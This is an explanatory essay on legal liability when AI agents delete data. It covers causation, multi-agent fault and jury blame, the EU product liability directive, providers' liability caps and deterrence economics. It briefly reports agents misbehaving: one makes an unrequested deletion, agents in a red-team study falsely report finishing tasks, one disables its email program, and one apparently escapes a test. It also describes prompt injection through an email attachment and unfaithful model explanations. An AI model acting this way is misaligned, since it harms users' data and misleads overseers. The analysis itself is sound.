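The claimant has to prove causation under both negligence and strict liability. The parcel company's client has to connect the lost records to one company's carelessness or to a defect in its product. This can be difficult because several things may have gone wrong at once. The model may have generated a deletion that nobody requested. The vendor may have let the agent delete files without approval, the parcel company may have given it too much access, and the employee may have worded the request badly. A stranger may also have hidden an instruction in a document that the agent read, an attack called prompt injection.

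The client doesn't have to pick one of these explanations. Under the usual test, a defendant's failure is a cause if the loss would not have happened without it, and one loss can have many such causes. If the employee wrote "clear out the old files" and the agent also erased current files, either a clearer request or an approval step would have saved those.

In the running example, the missing safeguard would have cut the yearly chance of a deletion from 2% to 0.5%, preventing three out of four deletions. A civil claimant normally has to show only that its account is more likely than not, so a 75% chance is enough, and the client could recover its whole $2 million. If the safeguard had cut the risk only to 1.2%, it would have prevented two out of five deletions, and on these figures alone the client would recover nothing. Courts prefer evidence about the particular deletion, which can change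 the answer. For instance, a 48-hour delay is useless if nobody would have noticed the deletion for a month.

Under this test, the client often doesn't need to explain what happened inside the model. If the agent had lacked permission to delete, the records would have survived no matter why it issued the command. The model's opacity therefore does little to protect the vendor, but it helps the model provider much more, because a client suing the provider would have to show that better training would have prevented this deletion.

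### The records and who holds them

| Possible cause | Records that would help | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behavior | Model version, everything the model received and generated, earlier test results | Vendor and model provider |
| The vendor's permissions | Standing instructions, list of tools, approval rules in force that day | Vendor |
| The parcel company's settings | Access rights, passwords, changed settings, backup history | Parcel company and its hosting provider |
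| The employee's request | The original message and any approvals given | Parcel company and vendor |
| A planted instruction | Every email, file or web page the agent read, and its origin | Parcel company and vendor |

The client holds almost none of these records. If it gets them, its expert would start with the deletion command and work backward. Suppose the employee asked the agent to merge duplicate entries, and the agent opened an email attachment shortly before the deletion. If the attachment contained hidden instructions to erase the file, that would point to an attack. The attacker may be impossible to find, so the client would argue that the vendor should have kept the agent from following instructions in attachments. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a company in the supply chain could be liable for creating a source of danger that someone else misused,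 according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

If the attachment is harmless, the expert could rerun the task. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects experts to vary the prompts and see how the outputs change. If the agent deleted the file in 30 of 1,000 runs with the employee's wording but in only two with a clearer request, the wording evidently mattered. The expert could also repeat the runs with a different model.

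Such experiments have limits. Du and Chen (2026), who propose a system called *Audita* for auditing groups of agents, explain that an exact replay requires the same model weights and a fully controlled environment. Repeated runs of a model hosted by a provider can usually give only statistical evidence, and the provider may have retired that version before the trial. A faithful rerun also needs a copy of the database from just before the deletion, which the client may no longer have.

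An agent's own report is weak evidence of what it did. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with email accounts and system access misbehave. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program instead, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

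### When nobody can identify the cause

Courts have occasionally relaxed the but-for test. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), workers with an asbestos-related cancer could not show which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let them sue any employer that had materially increased their risk of the disease. The taskforce sees no reason why this approach could not apply to AI. That may be optimistic, since English judges have kept *Fairchild* narrow. The cases also differ because medical science could not identify the responsible employer, whereas a log kept by the vendor could have shown whose failure caused the client's loss.

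American courts have a similar exception. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, who could not tell whose pellet had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. The client could use this reasoning only after showing that every company it sued had been careless.

English law has another exception for harm that several careless parties contributed to. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this exception applies even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Suppose three companies' agents flood a booking server with requests, and any two of them would have crashed it. None of the three is a but-for cause, but a court could still hold each careless company liable for materially contributing to the crash.

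### Agents from different companies

AI agents increasingly pass work to other agents. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that liability law still assumes a person chose a particular system. But a coordinating agent may choose other companies' agents while it works, in which case no human selected the combination that caused the harm.

Suppose the vendor's records agent asks a data firm's agent to find duplicate files. The data firm's agent wrongly lists the client's current file as a duplicate. The records agent sends the list to a hosting company's agent, which erases the file at once. Each company could plausibly blame another. The vendor's log shows a list arriving and an order going out. The data firm recorded its answer but not what happened next, and the hosting company sees only a valid order from a customer.

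All three failures are but-for causes, since a correct list, a check by the records agent or a delay at the hosting company would have saved the file. Suppose a court finds all three companies careless and puts 50% of the fault on the vendor, 30% on the data firm and 20% on the hosting company. Under apportionment, which American lawyers also call several liability, each company owes only its share. Under joint and several liability, the client can demand the full $2 million from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. The choice between these rules matters most when one company cannot pay.

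| | Either rule, all can pay | Apportionment, data firm bankrupt | Joint and several, data firm bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,428,571 |
| Data firm pays | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Hosting company pays | $400,000 | $400,000 | $571,429 |
| Client receives | $2,000,000 | $1,400,000 | $2,000,000 |

The last column divides the bankrupt firm's share in proportion to the others' fault. American law does this much more often than it splits the share equally, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Many states use a compromise in which a defendant owes the whole sum only if its fault reaches a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%. With a 51% threshold, the vendor in this case would owe $1 million, but one more percentage point of fault would make it liable for the full $2 million.

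Joint and several liability can be harsh on the hosting company, which may have to pay for the whole loss when it was only a fifth at fault. But it spares the client from having to prove how much each company contributed, which is the hardest part of the evidence. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) warns that these shares are difficult to prove when four companies supply the data, the base model, the fine-tuning and the deployment. Under joint and several liability, the shares become mainly a dispute among the companies, which have the logs.

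Under English law, some claimants don't have to prove whose failure caused the loss. A hospital has a duty to keep its patients safe, and it keeps that duty even if it uses someone else's technology. The taskforce therefore thinks an NHS trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps, and would have to seek a contribution from the developer. A company that stores business records is unlikely to owe its clients such a duty.

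Some multi-agent losses are harder to split by percentage. If two agents send the same delete command at the same moment, neither command is a but-for cause, because the other would have erased the file anyway. American courts generally treat both as causes if either alone would have been enough. But if the first command had already erased the file, the second caused nothing. Telling these cases apart could depend on whether two companies' clocks agree. Du and Chen criticise existing methods for naming a single culprit in such cases, and for overlooking losses that happened because an agent failed to send a stop command.

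### How jurors divide the blame

In American trials, juries often decide what percentage of the fault each party bears. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases involving AI, including one about lost data. At first the participants could blame the victim, the user, the company behind the AI or the AI itself. About 36% of those in the main analysis blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

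When the AI was removed as a party, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user, rather than the company behind the AI, in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. Part of this shift occurs because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. Even after allowing for that, the victim or user received extra blame in 27% of the answers.

Extra blame of this kind could greatly reduce what the client recovers. In the data-loss case, participants on average ended up putting 41% of the fault on the victim, who had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. A similar finding would cost the client about $820,000 of its $2 million. In a state that bars claimants who are at least 50% at fault, a finding of 50% would leave it with nothing. Real jurors hear lawyers and deliberate together, so they may divide the fault differently, but the client's lawyer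 should expect questions about backups.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would protect a victim when jurors put too much blame on a user who cannot pay, though they acknowledge that it does not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim. They also tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to avoid a threshold that bars the victim's claim, and few did. One participant preserved the claim by cutting the victim's share from 50% to 49%, and gave essentially the same explanation as before.

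For some discrimination claims, Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault.

### Inferring fault from the event

Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of carelessness. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and he won without showing what the staff had done wrong. Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may likewise infer fault without examining the underlying data.

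The principle traditionally applies only if such accidents seldom happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. Both conditions are hard for the client to meet. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent like the parcel company's, and 900 of them have the safeguard. Those 900 would have 4.5 deletions a year on average, and the 100 careless companies without it would have two. Fewer than a third of all deletions would then happen at careless companies, so a deletion alone would be weak evidence of carelessness. If only half the companies had the safeguard, four in five deletions would happen at careless companies, so a deletion becomes weaker evidence as more companies adopt the safeguard.

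Shared control can also prevent an inference of negligence, though courts have sometimes allowed one anyway. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court allowed the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, because he had been unconscious and they could explain what had happened. The client also doesn't know what the companies' agents did. But judges have applied *Ybarra* cautiously, and companies that deal with one another only through software work together less closely than a surgical team.

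### The EU's disclosure rules and presumptions

The EU product liability directive gives claimants more specific help. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved its start date forward by a day, so it covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The client cannot use the directive because the client is a company that lost business data, but it could help a woman whose photo-sorting agent erased her family pictures.

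Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence, such as the empty folder and her request to sort the pictures, to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. According to the recitals, this can include new documents that the company has to compile from its records, and judges can require it to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company shows that it needs evidence for its defence, it can also demand her records.

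The burden of proof stays with her, but under Article 10 the court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose what it should. The court will also presume one if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Erasing pictures it was supposed to sort might count as an obvious malfunction. Once she has established a defect, the court will presume it caused the loss if the damage is typical of such a defect.

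Some claims will remain excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. If the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must then presume them. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut these presumptions, for example with a log showing that another app deleted the claimant's pictures.

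The directive also helps people harmed when an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. If an agent was defective because it obeyed malicious text in an email, its manufacturer could not deduct the attacker's share from the compensation it owed. The manufacturer could still ask for a reduction if the victim had carelessly ignored a security update.

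The main weakness of these rules is that they work best when someone has kept a log. Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which is a problem when another company's agent made the mistake. Under the recitals, a missing logging function leads to a presumption of defect only if the law required one. Claimants have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. By then the logs may be gone, since even the AI Act's requirement that deployers keep logs for at least six months covers only high-risk systems.

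In the United States, the client can generally demand relevant documents from every company it sues, and from others by subpoena. But American courts mainly punish companies for losing evidence once a lawsuit was foreseeable, and a vendor that never logged what its agent read has not lost any evidence. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, the taskforce's draft suggested that English courts could deal practically with gaps left by a system that does not log key inputs, but a claimant cannot count on that.

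### Mandatory logs and agent identifiers

Srinivasan would require a record each time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it. Every agent would also have a verifiable identity linked to its developer. For losses involving several companies, she suggests that legislators choose among joint and several liability, proportional shares, and a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible. In the example with three agents, the vendor would be presumed primarily responsible but could rebut this with evidence of the data firm's mistake.

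Technical standards for identifying agents exist or are in development. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that these standards can show an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent register that links each agent to a person or company. With such a register, the woman with the lost pictures would at least know whom to sue. It would help victims less if an attacker ignored the register, or if an agent escaped a test, as OpenAI's did.

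Du and Chen propose that every agent digitally sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on. The order to erase the client's file would then cite the data firm's list, and nobody could alter the record unnoticed. These guarantees hold only if the agents communicate solely through the recorded channel and nobody steals the signing keys.

One objection is cost, since an agent may read thousands of pages for one task, and somebody has to store and protect them for years. Recording only deletions and exchanges between agents would be cheaper, but it would miss many planted instructions. Privacy is a more serious concern, because a complete log of the records agent's work would contain another copy of the client's billing data, which a thief could steal. Companies could keep the text themselves and share only digital fingerprints, short codes that would reveal any later change to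 it. That would avoid spreading the data further, but each company would still have to keep its own copy.

Even a complete log may not show which step was the mistake. *FALAT* (2026) describes Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Du and Chen report that when language models judged the logs in the original tests, the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. In a later comparison in *DeFA* (2026), a step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. An expert with weeks to study a $2 million loss should do better than these programs. For liability, it is also often enough to identify the company whose agent failed.

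A log doesn't necessarily show why the model generated the command, even if it includes the model's written reasoning. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning written before a deletion is better evidence than an apology written afterward, and it may show that the model had registered a warning. But it cannot establish that a particular flaw in the model's training caused the deletion.

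Test results would be more useful for a claim against the model provider, because they could show how often the model deletes things without being asked and whether comparable models do so less. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests a similar division of the evidence, in which the AI's characteristics at deployment determine the developer's liability, and the user's liability depends on how they acted given those characteristics. Evidence that the provider knew its model made unrequested deletions unusually often and did not tell the vendor would strengthen the client's case much more than any explanation the agent generated.

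## What do the service terms say about losses?

Even if the parcel company can use the logs to prove that the vendor was at fault, it may recover very little. It accepted the vendor's service terms when it bought the records agent, and software companies usually limit their liability in such terms. The vendor probably accepted similar terms from the model provider.

### A comparison of nine coding tools

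*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Two researchers separately read the versions online in February 2026. They labelled the clauses by subject, such as who owns the code and who is responsible for mistakes, and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed.

The providers consistently left users responsible for checking that the tool's work was correct and lawful. OpenAI, for instance, gives users ownership of its models' output but tells them to evaluate it for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Replit, which sells a platform for building software with AI, warns that its AI may write code with errors and accepts no responsibility for accuracy. Providers also widely disclaimed warranties, which are promises about a product's quality.

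Indemnities varied more. Replit's users must cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's users must cover claims arising from unauthorised use, from violations of the law or of other people's rights, and from content they submitted. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asks users to cover claims relating to what they put into its AI and what comes out.

Cursor's terms date from January 2026, so they probably applied to PocketOS in April unless it had negotiated its own terms. If a rental firm sued Anysphere for its losses that weekend, Anysphere could pass the claim to PocketOS only if the claim fit one of those categories. Anysphere might argue that the deletion violated the rental firm's rights, but PocketOS could answer that any violation was Anysphere's own.

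Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) address agents more directly, defining "Actions" as things the service does on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software, processing data or interacting with other systems. The user is responsible for all of them, even though Anthropic warns that they may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic also limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 if an agent erased years of family photographs.

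Treude concludes that such terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what the user intended. That approach was reasonable when the software suggested a line of code and a programmer accepted or rejected it. It fits the PocketOS deletion badly, because nobody asked for a deletion or had the chance to reject it. The study is a good guide to the standard wording, but it mixes consumer and business documents and can't show how often providers rely on these clauses. For Amazon's tool, it covers only a 2023 agreement on service levels.

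### The business terms

Companies usually buy access to a model on different terms from consumers. OpenAI's general business agreement from May 2025 caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap has exceptions, and the January 2026 version keeps them, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add rules for particular products, including agents.

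Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also have a 12-month cap. Google's contract for the Gemini API, which software developers use to access Google's models, has one too. ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap* reproduces the clause. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* has an AI-generated summary of the October 2026 terms for Google's cloud services more generally.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
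|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | For the Gemini API, payments in the previous 12 months |
| Claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement | Those related to its inputs and data, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Those related to its data and applications, or to breaches of the acceptable use policy |
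| Agents | Customer is responsible for their actions and purchases | No separate clause in the main terms | Use restrictions and the customer's indemnity extend to AI agents |

Microsoft had also begun to cover intellectual property claims over AI output by the end of 2023, with exclusions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Liability caps seem to be more common than these indemnities. The website State of AI cites a March 2025 benchmark by TermScout and Stanford's CodeX center in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability and 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity. The site wrongly attributes the cap in Anthropic's consumer terms to its business terms, so its figures are only a rough guide.

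OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct, for indemnities, and for fees the customer owes, while Anthropic lifts its cap only for indemnities. Both caps also apply equally to the customer's liability to the provider. But the exception for indemnities benefits OpenAI more than its customers, because the customers have promised to cover a wider range of claims than OpenAI has.

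Most contracts also exclude some kinds of loss altogether. Anthropic's terms exclude "consequential" and similar damages, including lost profits and lost data. If the vendor used the same clause, it could argue that it owes nothing because the parcel company's claim is for lost data. The parcel company would answer that the clause covers lost data only as a type of consequential loss, and that erasing the records the agent was supposed to manage causes a direct loss. It could add that it wants to recover the compensation it paid the client, not the value of the data. Even if the parcel company wins, the cap still limits what it can recover.

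Customers have even less protection when they use beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for a beta service to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and provide no indemnity. OpenAI accepts no liability at all for beta services. AI companies often release new agent features as betas, so customers may have the least protection while an agent's behavior is still unfamiliar.

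### Do the indemnities cover an agent's mistakes?

The providers' indemnities cover a narrow risk. Suppose the records agent adds a photograph to the parcel company's invoices, and the photographer sues for copyright infringement. An intellectual property indemnity from the vendor could cover that claim, but it would not cover a deletion, a false promise to a customer or a break-in at another company.

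Google Cloud describes its AI indemnity as covering intellectual property claims by third parties, assuming the customer follows responsible AI practices. A Google Cloud (2026) list of services covered by the indemnity included products called Agent Search and Agent Conversation, which could lead a customer to think, mistakenly, that Google pays for what these agents do.

Copyright protection may be weaker for an agent than for a chatbot. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its services or output with technology or content it did not provide, and OpenAI has a similar exclusion. An agent combines a model with tools, which other companies often supply. If the agent found the photograph with the vendor's own search tool, the model provider could argue that the tool caused the infringement. OpenAI also withdraws its protection if the customer ignored or disabled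 relevant safety features.

The customers' indemnities are more likely to cover an agent's conduct. OpenAI's business customers must cover third-party claims related to the applications they build on its models, and the records agent would be such an application. If OpenAI were the model provider and the client sued it, OpenAI could ask the vendor to reimburse whatever the client won, with no cap. The vendor would have a defence if OpenAI's own carelessness had caused the deletion, because California courts generally require very clear wording before making one company pay for another's active negligence.

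Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which includes claims related to data the customer provided. The client's complaint is about records that passed through the vendor's system, so Anthropic could try to use this clause. But the clause more naturally covers a customer who supplied data it had no right to share, and the vendor would have a good argument for that reading.

OpenAI's November terms have a separate clause on agents that makes the customer responsible for what they do, on the reasoning that the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them. The customer must also oversee agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes reviewing their actions. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer is responsible for the transaction and has to raise the error promptly with the bank or payment provider. The clause applies only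 between OpenAI and its customer, so it doesn't settle whether a seller can enforce an order that an agent placed by mistake.

### Who ends up with the $2 million loss?

Suppose the vendor's contract with the parcel company caps liability at one year's fees, and the vendor has given the model provider the kind of indemnity OpenAI requires. The client can choose which of the three companies to sue. The table assumes that the client wins the full $2 million, that the indemnity is enforceable, and that the companies have no claims against one another outside these terms.

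| The client sues | Parcel company loses | Vendor loses | Model provider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel company | $1,940,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The vendor | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| The model provider | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The cap saves the vendor $1.94 million if the client sues the parcel company, but nothing if the client sues the vendor directly. A well-advised vendor would therefore ask the parcel company for an indemnity against claims by its clients. The parcel company would then bear the whole $2 million in the second and third cases.

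The $60,000 is also only a maximum. To get any of it, the parcel company must prove that the vendor broke the contract or was careless. If the vendor sold the agent "as is", the deletion may not have broken the contract. If the deletion happens three months after the parcel company starts paying in monthly instalments, a cap based on past payments is only $15,000.

A single fault that affects many customers would also leave the vendor owing more than it could recover. Suppose the vendor pays the model provider $200,000 a year, and a faulty model update causes deletions that cost ten parcel companies $2 million each. The vendor owes its customers up to $600,000 in total under ten separate caps. It can recover at most $200,000 from the provider, because the cap in their contract applies to all ten losses combined.

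None of these terms reduces the client's claim, because the client never signed them. A cap would limit its claim only if it had agreed to one. That can happen without much thought, for instance if an employee accepts the vendor's terms to view the client's records in an online portal.

A chain of contracts can still weaken a claim against a company with which the claimant has no contract. In *Simaan v. Pilkington* (1988), a building contractor bought glass panels through a subcontractor, received them in the wrong colours and sued the manufacturer. The English Court of Appeal rejected the claim for lost money, partly because the companies had arranged their contracts so that each would claim against the one it had dealt with. The vendor could argue that the client likewise chose to rely on its contract with the parcel company.

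### When does the law override the terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes with business customers to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Arbitrators still apply the law on unfair terms, but other customers seldom learn what the arbitrators decide.

California law governs Anthropic's contracts with business customers outside Europe, and it does not let a company contract out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a barbecue sauce company accused its manufacturer of copying the sauce and taking its biggest customer. California's Supreme Court held that a contract can neither exclude nor limit damages for deliberate injury. It also said companies can still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract.

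Gross negligence is worse than ordinary carelessness but falls short of deliberate harm. California courts define it as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with disabilities drowned at a city's summer camp after her mother signed a release. The state's Supreme Court held that a release generally cannot protect anyone from liability for gross negligence. An arbitrator would probably be similarly suspicious of a very low cap on liability.

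A vendor that forgot an approval step was probably careless but not grossly negligent. A finding of gross negligence would be much more likely if the vendor had kept selling the product unchanged after its agent deleted files at several other customers. Anthropic's cap has no exception for gross negligence, but it applies only as far as the law allows. OpenAI's terms include a written exception, so its customers needn't first persuade an arbitrator that the law requires one.

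England has a broader test. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can cap its liability for breach or negligence only if the cap is reasonable. No business can limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Two decisions about faulty business software show how differently judges can apply the reasonableness test.

In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a council lost about £1.3 million because software overstated its population, leading the council to set a local tax too low. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000, about 8% of the loss. The courts found the cap unreasonable, noting that the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance and had not justified the figure. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), a computer retailer claimed about £5.5 million over a system that had performed badly. The supplier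 had capped its liability at the price of the system, about £105,000, or 2% of the claim. The Court of Appeal upheld the terms because both companies were experienced and had bargained as equals.

The vendor's cap is 3% of the client's loss, but these cases suggest the percentage matters less than the relationship between the companies. The parcel company's position would resemble the council's if it had to accept standard terms from a much larger, well-insured vendor, but would be more like the retailer's if its lawyers had spent a month negotiating a discount.

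The English test will often not apply to contracts with the model providers, even for British customers. For example, Anthropic places its UK business customers under Irish law and sends their disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. Irish law protects businesses less against terms that limit liability than the English statute does.

Consumers have more protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. A $100 limit on a loss caused by the company's carelessness could well fail this test. No contract can limit a claim under the EU product liability directive. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a business liable if its digital product damages a consumer's other digital content and reasonable care would have prevented the damage. That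 could cover an agent that erases someone's photographs, and any cap on the claim has to be fair.

To get past a liability cap in the United States, consumers mostly have to argue that it is unconscionable, meaning so one-sided that a court should refuse to enforce it. OpenAI caps its liability to consumers at $100 or the previous 12 months' payments, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. A subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year would have to win that argument to recover more than $240, and few people would hire a lawyer to make it.

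### Are the caps justified?

Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer its service without these limits. Providers have a reasonable case for some kind of cap. A model provider sells the same access to a novelist and to a hospital. The deployer controls backups and passwords, and the provider usually can't tell whether a customer keeps backups or has left a password that grants broad access where the agent can find it.

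The argument about price is weaker than it first appears, because the parcel company pays about $90,000 a year on average with or without the cap. With the cap, it pays the vendor $60,000, spends $20,000 on the safeguard and faces an expected loss of about $10,000. If the vendor removed the cap, paid for every deletion and installed the safeguard itself, it would have to add that $30,000 to its price, raising it to $90,000.

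The price argument works better when customers have different amounts to lose. If another company's records are worth only $20,000, its expected loss with the safeguard is $100 a year. A vendor that accepted unlimited liability and charged everyone the same price would make this company pay for the risks of much larger customers. A cap lets the vendor offer a low standard price, and customers with unusually valuable data must buy any extra protection they want.

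Critics reply that the customers who bear the risk cannot measure it. The Future of Life Institute accuses developers of using contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model". The running example supports this complaint. With a 2% chance of a deletion each year, the parcel company would expect to use the agent for 50 years before seeing one. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would see about 20 a year, so it would know far more about the risk than any customer, and it could change the product.

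The duty to supervise has a similar weakness. OpenAI can reasonably expect a customer to check a large payment before an agent sends it, but a company that had to review every file its agent changed would save little by using it. Treude adds that checking becomes harder as the software does more on its own, and that providers seldom explain these duties in the product, where users would notice them.

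The institute's model bill deals only with catastrophes. For everyday accidents, a moderate solution would let vendors keep a cap on losses that depend mainly on the customer's setup, but require a much higher cap on losses from actions the customer neither requested nor could have prevented. Vendors and customers would argue about which cap applied, though a good log would often settle the dispute. Caps may also reduce how much vendors spend on safety, since they save little by preventing losses they don't have to pay for.

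### What can larger customers negotiate?

Companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so there is little good evidence about the terms large customers get. One public example is the version of OpenAI's agreement offered to US government customers through a reseller. It omits the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI and removes the liability cap for fraud and for death or injury caused by negligence. OpenAI also cannot make a material change to the terms without the government's signature.

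Federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended indemnities, so OpenAI had to drop that clause to sell to them at all. The change is therefore weaker evidence of bargaining power than it seems. OpenAI kept the 12-month cap for other losses and still offers to cover only intellectual property claims. If an agent deleted a federal agency's records, the agency would in most cases face the same limit as an ordinary business.

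Buyers of other business software often ask for a "super-cap", a higher limit for specified losses such as data breaches. If the parcel company negotiated a super-cap for deletions of five times its annual fees, it could recover $300,000 and would still lose $1.7 million. An uncapped indemnity for claims by its clients would be worth far more, but a vendor earning $60,000 a year from the contract would probably not agree to it. The parcel company could instead ask for a fixed payment each time the agent deletes something without permission, although courts do not always enforce such terms.

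## Does liability make companies deploy safer agents?

A vendor that would owe only $60,000 for a $2 million loss has little financial reason to prevent it. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) sets out a simple model that economists use to work out how much care a company will take under a given liability rule.

### The accident model

Suppose a company spends x on care, and more care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). If the company expects to pay L after an accident, it will choose x to minimise x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the average cost of liability. The best choice for society minimises x + p(x)H, where H is the full harm. When L equals H, the two choices are the same, so a company that considers only its own money takes the amount of care that is best for society.

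In the running example, H is $2 million, and the safeguard prevents $30,000 of expected harm a year for $20,000. To see when further precautions stop being worth their cost, suppose the company could also pay someone $15,000 a year to review every deletion, cutting the chance of a wrongful deletion from 0.5% to 0.1%. The last three columns show the company's total yearly cost for three values of L.

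| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of a deletion | L = $60,000 | L = $2 million | L = $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $1,200 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Safeguard | $20,000 | 0.5% | $20,300 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Safeguard and review | $35,000 | 0.1% | $35,060 | $37,000 | $39,000 |

A company that bears the whole $2 million buys the safeguard but skips the review, which would prevent only $8,000 of expected harm. It would still lose a client's records once every 200 years on average. On these figures that is the right rate, because preventing more deletions would cost more than the records are worth.

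Suppose only the vendor can install the safeguard, and its contract caps what it owes at $60,000. The safeguard would save the vendor $900 a year in expected liability, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the vendor leaves it out. The cap would have to exceed about $1.33 million, or 22 years of fees, before the safeguard paid for itself. Too much liability is also wasteful. A company that expects to pay $4 million also buys the review, which costs $7,000 a year more than the extra safety is worth.

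In theory strict liability and negligence produce the same care, but a company can avoid a finding of negligence by taking only the precautions a court can check. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which no judge can find out. A vendor could install a well-known safeguard but skimp on testing its updates, since outsiders would struggle to say how much testing was enough. Under strict liability the vendor pays for every harmful deletion its agent makes, so better testing saves it money too.

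### When the client can't prove its case

This assumes that the client always wins. Suppose the vendor is strictly liable, with no cap, but clients can trace a deletion to its product only half the time. The safeguard then saves the vendor $15,000 a year and costs $20,000, so the vendor drops it. Clients would have to succeed at least two times in three for the safeguard to be worth buying. If the court doubled the award to $4 million, the saving would return to $30,000 and the vendor would keep the safeguard.

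In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) derives the general rule that damages should equal the harm multiplied by 1/q, where q is the chance that a company that should pay actually does. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies an award above the harm only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts mostly look instead at how badly the defendant behaved. In California a claimant must show malice, oppression or fraud, so a merely careless vendor would not pay double, however often such vendors escape liability. A legislature could change that, as Congress did when it tripled the damages for antitrust violations.

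The multiplier can become very large. Localio and colleagues (1991) matched about 30,000 New York hospital records with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed one. If victims of AI agents filed claims as rarely, the multiplier would be above 50 and the award for the client's records would exceed $100 million.

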